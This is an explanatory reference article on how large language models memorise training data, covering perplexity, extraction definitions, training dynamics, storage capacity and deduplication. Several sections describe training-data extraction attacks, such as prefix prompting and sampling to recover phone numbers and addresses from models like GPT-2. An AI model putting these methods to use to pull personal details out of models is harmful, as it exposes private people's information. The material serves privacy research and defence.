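# Memorisation of training data by large language models and why low perplexity signals extractable private content

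## What do perplexity, memorisation and extraction mean?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text by training on a vast collection of documents, such as web pages, books and computer code. The trained model can continue almost any passage a user gives it. Most of what it writes is new, but it sometimes outputs part of its training data word for word because training has stored that passage in the model. Researchers call this memorisation. It becomes a privacy problem when the stored passage contains personal information, such as a phone number or home address. Text scraped from the web contains a lot of personal information.

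A model gives passages it has memorised an unusually high probability, which researchers usually report as a low perplexity. Low perplexity is only a clue to memorisation, because a model also predicts clichés and number sequences well without having stored any particular document.

### From token probabilities to perplexity

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position, and these probabilities add up to 1. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the tokens before it:

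$$\Pr(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Pr(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers take logarithms. The loss on a passage is the negative logarithm of its probability, and training consists of adjusting the model to make this number small across the training data:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \Pr(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

A long passage has a larger loss than a short one simply because it has more tokens. Perplexity removes that effect by averaging over the tokens and then undoing the logarithm. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, an early and much-cited attack on the model GPT-2, define it this way:

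$$\mathcal{P}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \Pr(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 1 means the model predicted every token with certainty. A perplexity of 10 means it did as well, on average, as someone guessing among ten equally likely tokens at each step.

Take the line "Mary had a little lamb", treat each word as one token, and suppose that a model assigns these (invented) probabilities:

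| Token | Probability given the tokens before it | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Mary | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| had | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| a | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| little | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| lamb | 0.9 | 0.11 |

The probabilities multiply to 0.00009. The loss is 9.32, the average per token is 1.86, and the perplexity is $e^{1.86}$, or about 6.4. Half of the loss comes from the first word, which the model had to predict without any context. If "Mary" serves as the prompt and only the other four tokens count, the perplexity falls to about 3.2. A perplexity figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which tokens were counted.

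Older papers use a similar word for a different quantity. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) defines "log-perplexity" as the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability of the entire sequence, which is a total in bits, not divided by the number of tokens. The nursery rhyme's total would be 13.4 bits, while its average is 2.7 bits per token. In one experiment, the researchers planted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" in a small model's training data, and the trained model gave it a log-perplexity of 14.63. Because this is a total, it means the model gave the whole sentence a probability of about 1 in 25,000, and no other nine-digit number scored lower. Someone who mistook it for a per-token average would compute a perplexity of about 25,000 and wrongly conclude that the model had learned nothing.

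*The Secret Sharer* also gives the standard warning against inferring memorisation from perplexity alone. Any decent model of English should assign a higher probability to "Mary had a little lamb" than to "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data.

### How a model turns probabilities into text

A model's output depends on both its token probabilities and its decoding method, a separate rule that picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats.

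Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token, so the same prompt gives the same output every time. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. With k = 1, it is the same as greedy decoding. Studies of memorisation often use k = 40.

Temperature sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before sampling. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature, T, before converting them into probabilities. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at T = 1. At T = 2 they become 0.75 and 0.25, and at T = 0.5 they become roughly 0.99 and 0.01. As T approaches zero, the result approaches greedy decoding.

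The generation probability is the chance that the model outputs one exact continuation of a given prompt. It is the product of the probabilities that remain after these adjustments. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) note in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* that this probability is always 0 or 1 under greedy decoding.

This all-or-nothing result can mislead. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, gave the open model Pythia 12B the first 50 tokens of a training passage and looked for the next 50. Greedy decoding reproduced 36 of them correctly. At the next position the right token was only the second likeliest, so greedy decoding took the other one and wandered off. Every remaining token of the true passage would have been the model's first choice. Top-k sampling with k = 40 produced the whole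 suffix 16.2% of the time, or about once in six tries. A greedy test would have recorded this passage as safe. (How perplexity converts into odds of this kind is a question for later.)

### Four claims about a passage

Researchers call a passage a member if it was in the training data, whether or not the model can reproduce it. They usually count near-duplicates too, since changing a comma does not make a text new. Tests never extract most members, so failing to extract a passage is no evidence that the developer left it out.

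In this reference, a model has memorised a training passage if it gives that specific passage a higher probability than general predictability explains. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collects the many other definitions in the literature. Some count approximate copies, within a set number of edits. Counterfactual definitions compare a model that trained on the passage with one that did not. This approach is the cleanest in principle, but it needs extra training runs, which few people can afford for a large model.

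Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) argue in *The Files are in the Computer* that memorisation happens during training and that a copied output is only its symptom. They were answering a defence OpenAI offered when the *New York Times* sued it over copied articles, that the newspaper had manipulated the model into producing them. The economist Tyler Cowen had made the same point by joking that you can find today's front page in a toothpick if you measure it in just the right way and convert the length to binary. A sufficiently elaborate prompt can indeed contain the answer, just as the toothpick's measurement has to contain the whole article. But when a model continues a few opening sentences with hundreds of words of one particular article, those words come from somewhere other than the prompt.

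Extraction means getting the memorised passage out by prompting. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues gave the definition from which most later ones descend. A string s of N tokens is extractable from a model f if some prefix c exists for which s is the model's likeliest continuation of that length:

$$s \leftarrow \underset{s':\,|s'|=N}{\arg\max}\; f(s'\mid c)$$

Nobody can search all possible continuations, so in practice greedy decoding or another decoding method is used to approximate the maximum. The same researchers used extractability to define k-eidetic memorisation, named after eidetic (photographic) memory. A model has k-eidetically memorised s if s is extractable and appears in at most k training examples. For GPT-2, an example is one web page, so a string that occurs fifty times on a single page still counts as k = 1.

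The number k separates harmless recall from the worrying sort. Every model has to store the spelling of common words, which occur in a huge number of documents. GPT-2 could complete a San Francisco address with a correct postcode, and the city's postcodes are presumably on many pages. A private person's phone number might be on one or two. Small k is a rough guide only: a company's internal documents may mention an unreleased product thousands of times, and its name is still a secret. (The letter has an unrelated meaning in top-k sampling, and yet another in papers that speak of "k tokens of context".)

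As its inventors pointed out, the definition would make every string extractable, because a model that follows instructions will repeat any sentence it is asked to. They avoided this problem by using only short prompts. Cooper and colleagues asked an instruction-following version of the open model OLMo 2 to repeat 3,000 training passages and 3,000 passages it had never seen. It copied both kinds at essentially the same rate, so its success on the training passages is not evidence that it memorised them. Cooper and colleagues now reserve "extractable memorization" for passages that are more probable under the model than comparable unseen text and would almost certainly appear within a realistic number of attempts.

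Most studies test for discoverable extraction. The experimenter splits a passage from the training data into a prefix and a suffix, prompts the model with the prefix and checks whether it outputs the suffix. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model receives the first four words and greedy decoding returns the number, the number is extractable. In the paper's experiments, the suffix was 50 tokens long, about 25 words in that data, and had to match exactly.

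This test assumes that the experimenter already has the training data, which an outside attacker normally does not. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, therefore use "extractable memorisation" only for what an attacker can recover without that access. They describe discoverable memorisation as an upper bound on extractable memorisation. Earlier studies had found a huge gap between the two: prefix tests put discoverable memorisation at roughly 1% of the training data for many models, while the attack on GPT-2 had confirmed only about 600 passages. Nasr and colleagues concluded that most of the gap arose because the attacks had produced far more training text than anyone could verify by hand.

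An extraction rate depends on the prompt and decoding method as well as the model, so "upper bound" is too strong if it suggests that the prefix test finds everything. Greedy decoding misses some memorised passages, as the Pythia example showed, and so do short prefixes. In a sample weighted towards heavily duplicated text, Carlini, Lee and colleagues extracted 33% of sequences from a 6-billion-parameter model with 50 tokens of context and 65% with 450. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) describes tests that placed unrelated documents before the prefix. Some suffixes came out regardless, while others, close to the cut-off for counting as extracted, appeared or disappeared depending on those documents.

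*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) examined reproduction in ordinary use, where nobody is trying to extract training data. It gave the chatbots of that time everyday tasks, such as writing a tutorial or a film review. On average, 8–15% of the text they produced belonged to strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared online. A 50-character match can easily be a stock phrase, though people writing on the same tasks generally overlapped less with online text. Long matches were rare, with about 2.5% of outputs containing one of 100 characters and about 0.01% containing one of 1,000.

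The researchers had to substitute a web snapshot for the chatbots' undisclosed training data. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, avoided that problem by testing three open models whose training data they could search in full. When the prompt was a natural sentence from outside the training data, at most 3 outputs in 10,000 were complete copies of 50 tokens or more. With prefixes from training documents, the figure was between 14 and 52. In three of four comparisons, giving the models no prompt produced about as much training text as the prefixes did, or more. Most of the text produced without a prompt was duplicated licences, code and templates, which complicate counts of copied text but pose little threat to privacy.

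### Why public text can still be private

GPT-2 was trained on public web pages, and everything that Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues extracted from it came from those pages. One output contained a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. The person had posted these publicly as contact details for a software project, so a reader may fairly ask what harm a model does by repeating them.

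The usual answer is contextual integrity, a theory that Nissenbaum (2004) set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places. On this view, each social setting has norms about what is appropriate to reveal there and where that information may go next. A flow of information that breaks those norms violates privacy, whether or not the information is secret. The *Privacy* section of *Bit by Bit*, a social research textbook, gives medical records as an example. Many patients would be comfortable with their doctor sharing their records with another doctor but would object strongly if the doctor sold the records to a marketing company.

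Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, apply the theory to language models. A flow of information has five features: the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. Changing any of them can change what people may reasonably expect. In the software case, the subject and the details stay the same, but the sender is now a model, the recipient may be a stranger who asked about something else, and the understanding that the number was for questions about the software no longer applies. Brown and colleagues add that some public text was posted to hurt someone, and that a model can make information harder to correct or erase. They conclude that developers should train only on text that people explicitly produced for public use, which would rule out much of the web.

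Others think verbatim copying gets too much attention. *Position* (2025), subtitled "Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!", calls the threat overstated because developers train on large, varied collections with few passes over the data, and exact extraction usually requires repetition. It cites the GPT-2 study as evidence that text seen fewer than four times poses no significant risk. That is a strange reading, because the study recovered names, phone numbers and email addresses from strings that each appeared in only one document. Part of the conflict may be about counting, since one document can repeat a string many times, but it is not unusual for a page to repeat someone's name and number.

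Contextual integrity also means that no measurement of the model can settle by itself whether an output violates privacy. A company's switchboard number and a private person's mobile number can have exactly the same perplexity, but only the mobile number is likely to be a privacy violation when the model outputs it.

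## Why does training make text a model has seen unusually likely?

A language model starts with random weights, the adjustable numbers (also called parameters) that determine its predictions. The standard way of training them treats every token alike, so it does not distinguish one person's phone number from the grammar and general knowledge that the developer wants the model to learn.

### One training step

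At each step, the training software takes a batch of passages, runs the model on them and computes the loss, the negative log-probability defined earlier. It then works out the gradient, a list that gives, for every weight, how quickly the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Moving every weight a short way in the opposite direction lowers the loss. For a batch of m passages, Carlini and colleagues write the update in *The Secret Sharer* in essentially this form:

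$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{old}}-\eta\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_j,\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here θ stands for the weights and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step.

The effect is easiest to see at a single position in the text. If the model gives token v a raw score z, and so a probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to that score is

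$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_v}=\begin{cases}p_v-1 & \text{if } v \text{ is the token that came next}\\ p_v & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A training update pushes up the score of the token that came next and pushes down the scores of all the others. Suppose the model has to predict one digit of a phone number and gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1. A step of size 1, applied directly to the scores, raises the right digit's score by 0.9 and lowers each of the others by 0.1. The right digit's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.23. If the same happened at every position of a nine-digit number, the probability of the whole number would rise from one in a billion to about one in 500,000. A real step is far smaller, and it changes weights that the model also uses for other text, but it pushes in the same direction.

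Training pushes up the score of the correct next token, but only weakly when the model already gives that token a high probability. If the model gives "lamb" a probability of 0.9 after "Mary had a little", the push on its score is only 0.1 (1 − 0.9). The push is strongest for tokens the model gave a low probability, which often include names and numbers.

Carlini and colleagues point out in their study of GPT-2 that the best possible solution to this training objective would be to memorise which token follows every prefix in the training set.

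### Why a phone number has to be memorised

A model can lower its loss on ordinary prose without storing any of it. After training on thousands of recipes, it will predict "preheat the oven to" fairly well in a recipe it has never seen. With a phone number whose digits were chosen at random, the model can learn from general patterns that a digit comes next, and perhaps which area codes exist, but each remaining digit is still equally likely to be any of ten, which gives a perplexity of 10. The model can get below that only by memorising that particular number. The same is true of a password, unless its owner chose something predictable.

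*The Secret Sharer* shows how readily this happens. Carlini and colleagues added one sentence containing a social security number to 5 megabytes of financial news, then trained a small network of about 600,000 weights to predict the text one character at a time. Given the start of the sentence and the first two digits of the number, the network completed the other seven. In a related test with a random number, the researchers could still extract the number when they stored each weight in 8 bits, which shrank the network to about 0.6 megabytes. The news text takes up 1.7 megabytes even when compressed, so the network could not have held a complete copy of it.

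### Memorisation without overfitting

A model overfits when it does much better on its training data than on new data. The usual check is to compare its average loss on the training set and on a separate test set. GPT-2 shows little overfitting by this measure. Its developers trained it for about 12 epochs (full passes through the data), and its training loss was only about 10% below its test loss. Carlini and colleagues still extracted hundreds of training passages from it.

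A model can memorise some training passages without overfitting, because overfitting is judged by average loss, which a few memorised passages barely change. If a model memorised one passage in 10,000 perfectly and did no better than usual on the rest, its average training loss would fall by about 0.01%. Earlier work had shown that overfitting is enough to make a model leak its training data, and many people assumed it was also necessary.

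The training curves in *The Secret Sharer* give more direct evidence. Carlini and colleagues placed a canary, a sentence containing a random nine-digit number, near the start of a small training set and kept the text in the same order every epoch. After each batch they estimated the canary's exposure, a score in bits for how highly the model ranks it among all alternatives of the same format. Exposure jumped whenever the model trained on the batch containing the canary, then fluctuated and sometimes fell over the other batches.

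After one epoch, the canary's exposure was 3 bits. The researchers describe it as eight (2³) times likelier than another random number, though strictly the score means that it ranked in the top eighth of the billion possibilities. After three epochs, exposure was 8 bits, and someone with access to the model would have needed over 100 times fewer guesses to find the number.

A second run used even less text, so that the network would overfit quickly. Its test loss was lowest after ten epochs and then rose. Exposure also peaked at epoch ten and was lower at epoch 40, although the canary was still the most likely of all the candidates. If overfitting caused the memorisation, exposure should have kept rising after epoch ten. A developer who stopped training at the lowest test loss, a standard remedy for overfitting, would have stopped when exposure was highest.

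### How memories form and fade

Those curves come from one canary in a small network of a kind that few developers now use for language models. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied the same process in Pythia, whose developers published snapshots from throughout its training. They compared passages the finished model reproduces with passages it does not. In the version with 1 billion parameters, the losses on the two kinds of passage diverge within the first 1,000 steps, less than 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model's first choice is correct for over 80% of the tokens in the memorised passages, almost twice the figure for the others. Its score on a test of basic grammar levels off at about the same time, so it was memorising passages while still learning English.

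Eichin and colleagues also asked why some passages stay in the model while others fade. The effect of one update on a passage x is approximately

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}(x)\approx-\lVert g_x\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert\,\cos(g_x,u)$$

where g is the gradient of the loss on x and u is the change that the update subtracts from the weights. If the two point in similar directions, the cosine is positive and the loss on x falls. If they point in opposing directions, the update makes the passage less likely, even though it came from entirely different text.

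For memorised passages that occur more than five times in the training data, the cosine between a passage's gradient and its own update averages 0.3 to 0.4, compared with about 0.18 for passages the model does not memorise. For most of training, updates from other text make these frequent passages less likely, so the model keeps forgetting them and needs the repetition to relearn them. Memorised passages that occur five times or fewer match their own updates less closely, at about 0.25, but updates from other text hardly affect them. This second group is more worrying for privacy because a private person's details seldom appear many times. The researchers used only 32 passages per group and simulated the updates at saved snapshots, so this is only a plausible account of what happened during Pythia's training.

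A model can memorise a sequence after only a few exposures. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained small models on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits each, then replaced the whole set with new sequences. Accuracy fell to chance, but it recovered much faster than it had risen the first time, and the largest one-layer model learned some new sequences after a single presentation. Practice had made the models faster at memorising, and because the bits were random, the gain cannot come from a better grasp of language. The experiment counts a sequence as memorised once the model predicts 90% of it correctly, which is a looser standard than extraction because a phone number with one wrong digit would pass.

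### Does accuracy require memorisation?

Perhaps a better training method would learn only the general patterns and leave the rest. There is a body of theory that suggests this would make models less accurate. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, studies models that assign labels to examples, such as the name of the object in a photograph. His definition of memorisation is a counterfactual one:

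$$\text{mem}(i)=\Pr[\text{correct on } i\mid \text{trained with } i]-\Pr[\text{correct on } i\mid \text{trained without } i]$$

His argument assumes that the data consists of many small groups of similar cases, and that the group sizes have a long tail, with a few common groups and a great many rare ones. The learner is not given the frequency of each group, and often cannot predict a group's label without training on at least one member. In a training set of n examples, some groups will then appear exactly once.

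Suppose a collection of text mentions the mayor of a small town once and the code to somebody's bicycle lock once. A question about the mayor may well come up later, but nobody will ask about the lock. If the learner cannot distinguish the useful fact from the useless one, its best policy is to store both, because storing the useless fact does little harm and leaving out the useful one lowers accuracy.

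Feldman puts a price on not doing so. A special case of his main theorem is

$$\text{error}\;\ge\;\text{lowest achievable error}+\tau_1\times\mathbb{E}[\text{one-off examples the model gets wrong}]$$

where τ₁ is the expected frequency of a group, given that it appeared once in the training data. In his numerical example there are 50,000 groups, the frequency of the i-th most common is proportional to 1/i, and the learner sees 50,000 examples. About 17% of the examples are one-offs, and each one that the learner fails to fit adds about 0.47/n to its error. A learner that does not fit them well ends up about 7 percentage points worse than the best possible one.

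This argument covers only labels. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) extends it to entire training examples, using a task that resembles next-token prediction. The data comes in groups, each with its own random string of bits. A training example gives the group's name and the beginning of its string, with some bits flipped at random. At test time, the model gets another beginning of the same group's string and must predict the next bit.

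Say the only training example from group 17 is 0110100. The test might ask what follows 01, or what follows 01101. The learner cannot know which, so it has to keep all seven bits, typing errors included, even though the test will use only one of them. For n examples of d bits each, Brown and colleagues prove that any learner close to the best achievable accuracy satisfies

$$I(X;M\mid P)=\Omega(nd)$$

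The left side is how much information the model M gives about the training set X to someone who already knows everything about the source P of the data. The right side means that this amount grows at least in proportion to the size of the training set. The information covers even examples from groups so rare that ignoring them would barely increase the learner's error, if it could identify them.

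The result assumes that the groups are independent, which is a big simplification for language, and that a substantial share of the examples are one-offs. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, show how strongly the result depends on the second assumption. In one of their problems, the memorisation required falls in proportion to the number of examples from a group. In another, taken from Brown and colleagues, each additional example cuts it to about a quarter. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples also help a model handle new combinations of them.

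The theory explains why a training method that readily stores things it has seen once will tend to be more accurate. Such a method will also store secrets, unless the developer removes them or limits what the model can learn from any one document. The theory does not prove that a model has to memorise a credit card number, because the argument needs a learner that cannot tell useful one-offs from useless ones, and a card number has a recognisable format. A canary is useless by design, because it is unrelated to anything in the test data. The theorem of Brown and colleagues concerns the information a model stores, and does not show that an attacker could recover it in a reasonable time. However, simple attacks on small classifiers trained on artificial data recovered over 97% of the bits in one-off examples.

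### How much can a model store?

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity by taking the phone-number argument to its extreme and training models on nothing but random strings. Each string had 64 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Since 2,048 is 2¹¹, a string contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information, and no general rule can predict any of it. If a trained model's loss on a string is below 704 bits, the difference must be memory. For N strings the total is

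$$\text{bits memorised}=704N-\sum_{j=1}^{N}\bigl(-\log_2 \Pr(x_j)\bigr)$$

The researchers trained models of up to 20 million parameters on datasets of different sizes. The models memorised small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so the models did not use most of the extra precision for memorisation.

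Later experiments also find that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters, but their estimates of the constant differ. Nguyen and colleagues estimate 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter from their binary sequences. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), which follows the method of Morris and colleagues in a different set-up, gets about 0.78 and describes such figures as amounts a model achieved, not upper limits. It is safer to read the 3.6 figure this way too, because training does not always find the best possible weights.

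By any of these numbers, a model can store very little about the average passage. Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 29 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits per training token. Spread evenly, that would make a 50-token passage about 7% more probable, which is too small a change to notice in its perplexity.

But a model can spread its capacity unevenly. A random ten-digit number contains about 33 bits, which roughly nine parameters can hold. A 50-token passage that would have a perplexity of 10 if the model had not memorised it takes about 166 bits to store in full, so 29 billion bits would be enough for about 170 million such passages, or one in every 1,700 in the training data. The true number must be lower if 3.6 bits per parameter is about right, since the model also needs capacity for everything else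 it has learned, but even a tiny fraction of 15 trillion tokens is a lot of text.

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment on carefully deduplicated web text. As the training set grew, the model memorised less about each passage. On the largest sets, it reproduced training passages at almost exactly the same rate as passages it had never seen, so general predictability could account for all the successes. This is reassuring for a typical document that appears once, but it is weaker evidence about exceptional documents, because an overall rate, like an average loss, barely changes if only a handful are memorised.

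### Where is memorised text held?

Modern language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward layers process each position separately. Nguyen and colleagues tested which kind stores memorised sequences. When they switched a one-layer model's training to new data, it forgot the old sequences. They then restored the old feed-forward weights but kept the new attention weights. Without further training, this hybrid predicted the old sequences better than chance. Attention seems to identify which sequence the model is processing, while the feed-forward weights store what comes next.

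The evidence from Pythia is more mixed. Eichin and colleagues found that most of the learning on memorised passages took place in the lower layers, especially in their feed-forward parts. But when they set the most influential weights to zero, leaving out those that represent the input tokens, most of the weights they removed were in attention layers. Removing a tiny share of the model's weights stopped it reproducing nearly all of the sampled passages and barely affected its loss on the comparison text. In models of up to 1 billion parameters, disabling one attention head (a single unit of an attention layer) was enough. The two results are compatible because a component can be essential for retrieving a passage without storing it.

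Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for memorisation in particular combinations of weights, called directions, rather than in individual layers or heads. They measured curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. A skill used on many texts depends on directions that have high curvature for all of them. Each memorised passage depends on its own directions, which matter little to other text and so have low curvature on average. When the researchers removed the directions with the lowest curvature from three layers of the open model OLMo 2 7B, exact recitation of a set of memorised passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%.

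The edit raised perplexity on other text from 19 to about 23, and the model kept only 66–74% of its original performance on arithmetic and 74–86% on factual questions answered from memory. Logical reasoning was nearly unaffected. Performance fell most on rarely mentioned facts, which fits the long-tail theory, since knowledge of an obscure company's chief executive and a memorised passage may depend on the same kind of narrow structure.

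Other work suggests that a model does not store a memorised paragraph in one place. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) summarises earlier findings that many separate triggers in the prefix each encode part of the continuation, and the model's ordinary language skills fill the gaps. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, traced the parts of a network that carry out recitation. They found that the parts that start recitation can also sustain it, while some other parts can only sustain it.

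How easily memorised text can be separated from the rest of the model also depends on the text. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained models on 100 short stories repeated 128 times, and in a second experiment attached random strings of tokens to the repeated stories. They then tried to find and disable the neurons responsible for the memorised text. The better of their two methods removed the random strings with little damage to the model, but ordinary stories were much harder to remove because the model had stored them using the same components it used for language in general. An email containing a phone number mixes the two kinds of text, since the digits are close to random and the sentence around them is ordinary prose.

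## Which passages get memorised, and what reduces it?

Models are most likely to memorise passages that occur many times in their training data, and large models memorise more than small ones. To reduce memorisation, developers can remove duplicates, change the training method or filter out personal information. Trying these measures also tests explanations of why models memorise, because removing a real cause should make them memorise less.

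### Repetition, model size and prompt length

The best-known measurements, from 2022, are in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. Carlini and colleagues studied GPT-Neo, a family of four open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte public collection of text. Because a random sample of the Pile would contain few heavily repeated passages, the researchers grouped sequences by how often each occurred, from a few times to hundreds of times, and drew 1,000 from each group. They repeated this for ten lengths of up to 500 tokens, which gave about 500,000 sequences. They then ran the prefix test described earlier, with the last 50 tokens of each sequence as the suffix.

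The success rate rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of each factor, so multiplying a factor by ten added about the same number of percentage points whatever its starting value. A tenfold increase in the number of parameters added 19 points. Models seldom reproduced passages that occurred only a few times, but the 2.7-billion-parameter model completed 53.6% of those that occurred 100 times when given 150 tokens of context. Longer prompts also raised the rate.

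Larger models are also better at predicting text they have never seen, which could produce the same trend without any extra memorisation. To test this, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on a different collection of web pages. It completed about 6% of the sequences, compared with 40% for the GPT-Neo model of similar size, and larger versions of GPT-2 did little better than smaller ones. GPT-2's successes were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. Most of GPT-Neo's successes must therefore have come from memorisation.

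These percentages are high because the sample is full of duplicates. In a uniform random sample, the largest GPT-Neo model completed 7% of sequences given nearly 1,000 tokens of context, and GPT-2 completed 2%.

An attacker who does not have the training data cannot supply prompts like these. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, therefore studied what models produce without a prompt. They generated large amounts of text from models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and counted how often each 100-character training sequence appeared. On average, a sequence that occurred ten times in the training data appeared in the generated text about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. If the models had matched the frequencies in their data, the ratio would have been ten.

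Kandpal and colleagues did not settle the reason. Part of it may be that a sequence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a small gain on each token multiplies into a large gain for the whole sequence. Doubling the number of passes over the training data (epochs) also roughly tripled how often the model generated training sequences, however often those sequences appeared in the data.

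The trends do not fully carry over from one model family to another. OPT, a later family from Meta, was also trained on much of the Pile, but its 66-billion-parameter model reproduced a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model, which is about 500 times smaller. OPT's developers had removed duplicates and changed the mix of sources, and Carlini and colleagues could not tell which of these changes made the difference.

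### Experiments with planted text

The effect of repetition is hard to measure from natural duplicates, because text that occurs hundreds of times tends to be unusual in other ways. Software licences and web templates, for instance, are also quite predictable. Exact counts also miss near-copies. According to *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), a tenth of the sequences that occur 32 times in the Pile have more than 32 additional near-copies. A model that memorises one of these sequences has been trained on at least twice as many copies as the exact count suggests.

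In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by planting passages in the training data. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. They randomly assigned each passage a number of copies, from 0 to 256, and removed any web documents that already matched the passages. The passages with no copies served as a control. Some passages were made-up biographies, with details such as a date of birth and an email address.

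Memorisation again rose with repetition, and the larger model needed fewer copies. After 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens could supply a missing detail almost every time if the attacker already knew most of the others. It did much worse when the attacker knew only the person's name. Success also depended on the type of detail, so a model can memorise one fact about a person but not another in the same document.

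For planted Wikipedia passages, the same model's loss was detectably lower with 4 copies than with none, but its word-for-word recall improved only with 16 or more. Low loss can therefore reveal memorisation before a simple test can extract the passage.

A model can learn personal details even when the wording changes each time they appear. Wei and colleagues trained another pair of models on biographies that they had reworded for each occurrence, and these models could also supply the missing details. At high levels of repetition, the larger one answered more accurately when given only a name than the model that had seen identical copies, perhaps because varied wording taught it the facts separately from any one sentence.

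The amount of other text also matters. The same number of copies left a weaker trace in models trained on 500 billion tokens than in those trained on 100 billion. In an extreme case from *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini and colleagues tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails. They planted a canary 10,000 times among more than a billion training sequences, and its exposure reached only 10 bits, far too low to extract it.

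Timing also has a large effect. When Wei and colleagues planted passages only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them. Planting them only in the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading the copies throughout training. This fits the evidence from Pythia that updates from other text gradually erase many memorised passages.

Two recommendations are to dilute sensitive data in a larger training set and to place it early in training. Dilution protects any given record, but a larger collection of web text will also contain more people's records. Placing sensitive data early requires a developer to know which passages are sensitive, and a developer who knows that could usually leave them out.

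### Removing duplicates

If repetition causes memorisation, removing repeated text should reduce it. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues tested this on C4, a large collection of web pages, in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021). C4's creators had already removed repeated paragraphs, but one 61-word sentence about wedding designs still appeared 61,036 times.

Their first method looks for identical strings of at least 50 tokens. It sorts every position in the dataset alphabetically by the text that starts there, which brings identical passages next to each other, so a single pass through the list can find them. The second method looks for documents that are nearly the same, such as two flight advertisements that differ only in the cities and dates. It breaks each document into a set of short, overlapping phrases and estimates what share of the phrases two documents have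 in common:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If two documents share a lot of text, a slower check counts the edits needed to turn one into the other. The exact-duplicate method removed about 7% of C4's tokens, and the near-duplicate method removed about 3% of its documents.

Lee and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version of the dataset and generated 100,000 samples from each model without a prompt. After one epoch, 1.926% of the tokens generated by the model trained on the original data belonged to strings of 50 or more tokens copied from the training data. This fell to 0.189% with near-duplicates removed and 0.138% with exact duplicates removed. Deduplication did not worsen perplexity on other text overall, and improved it in some tests.

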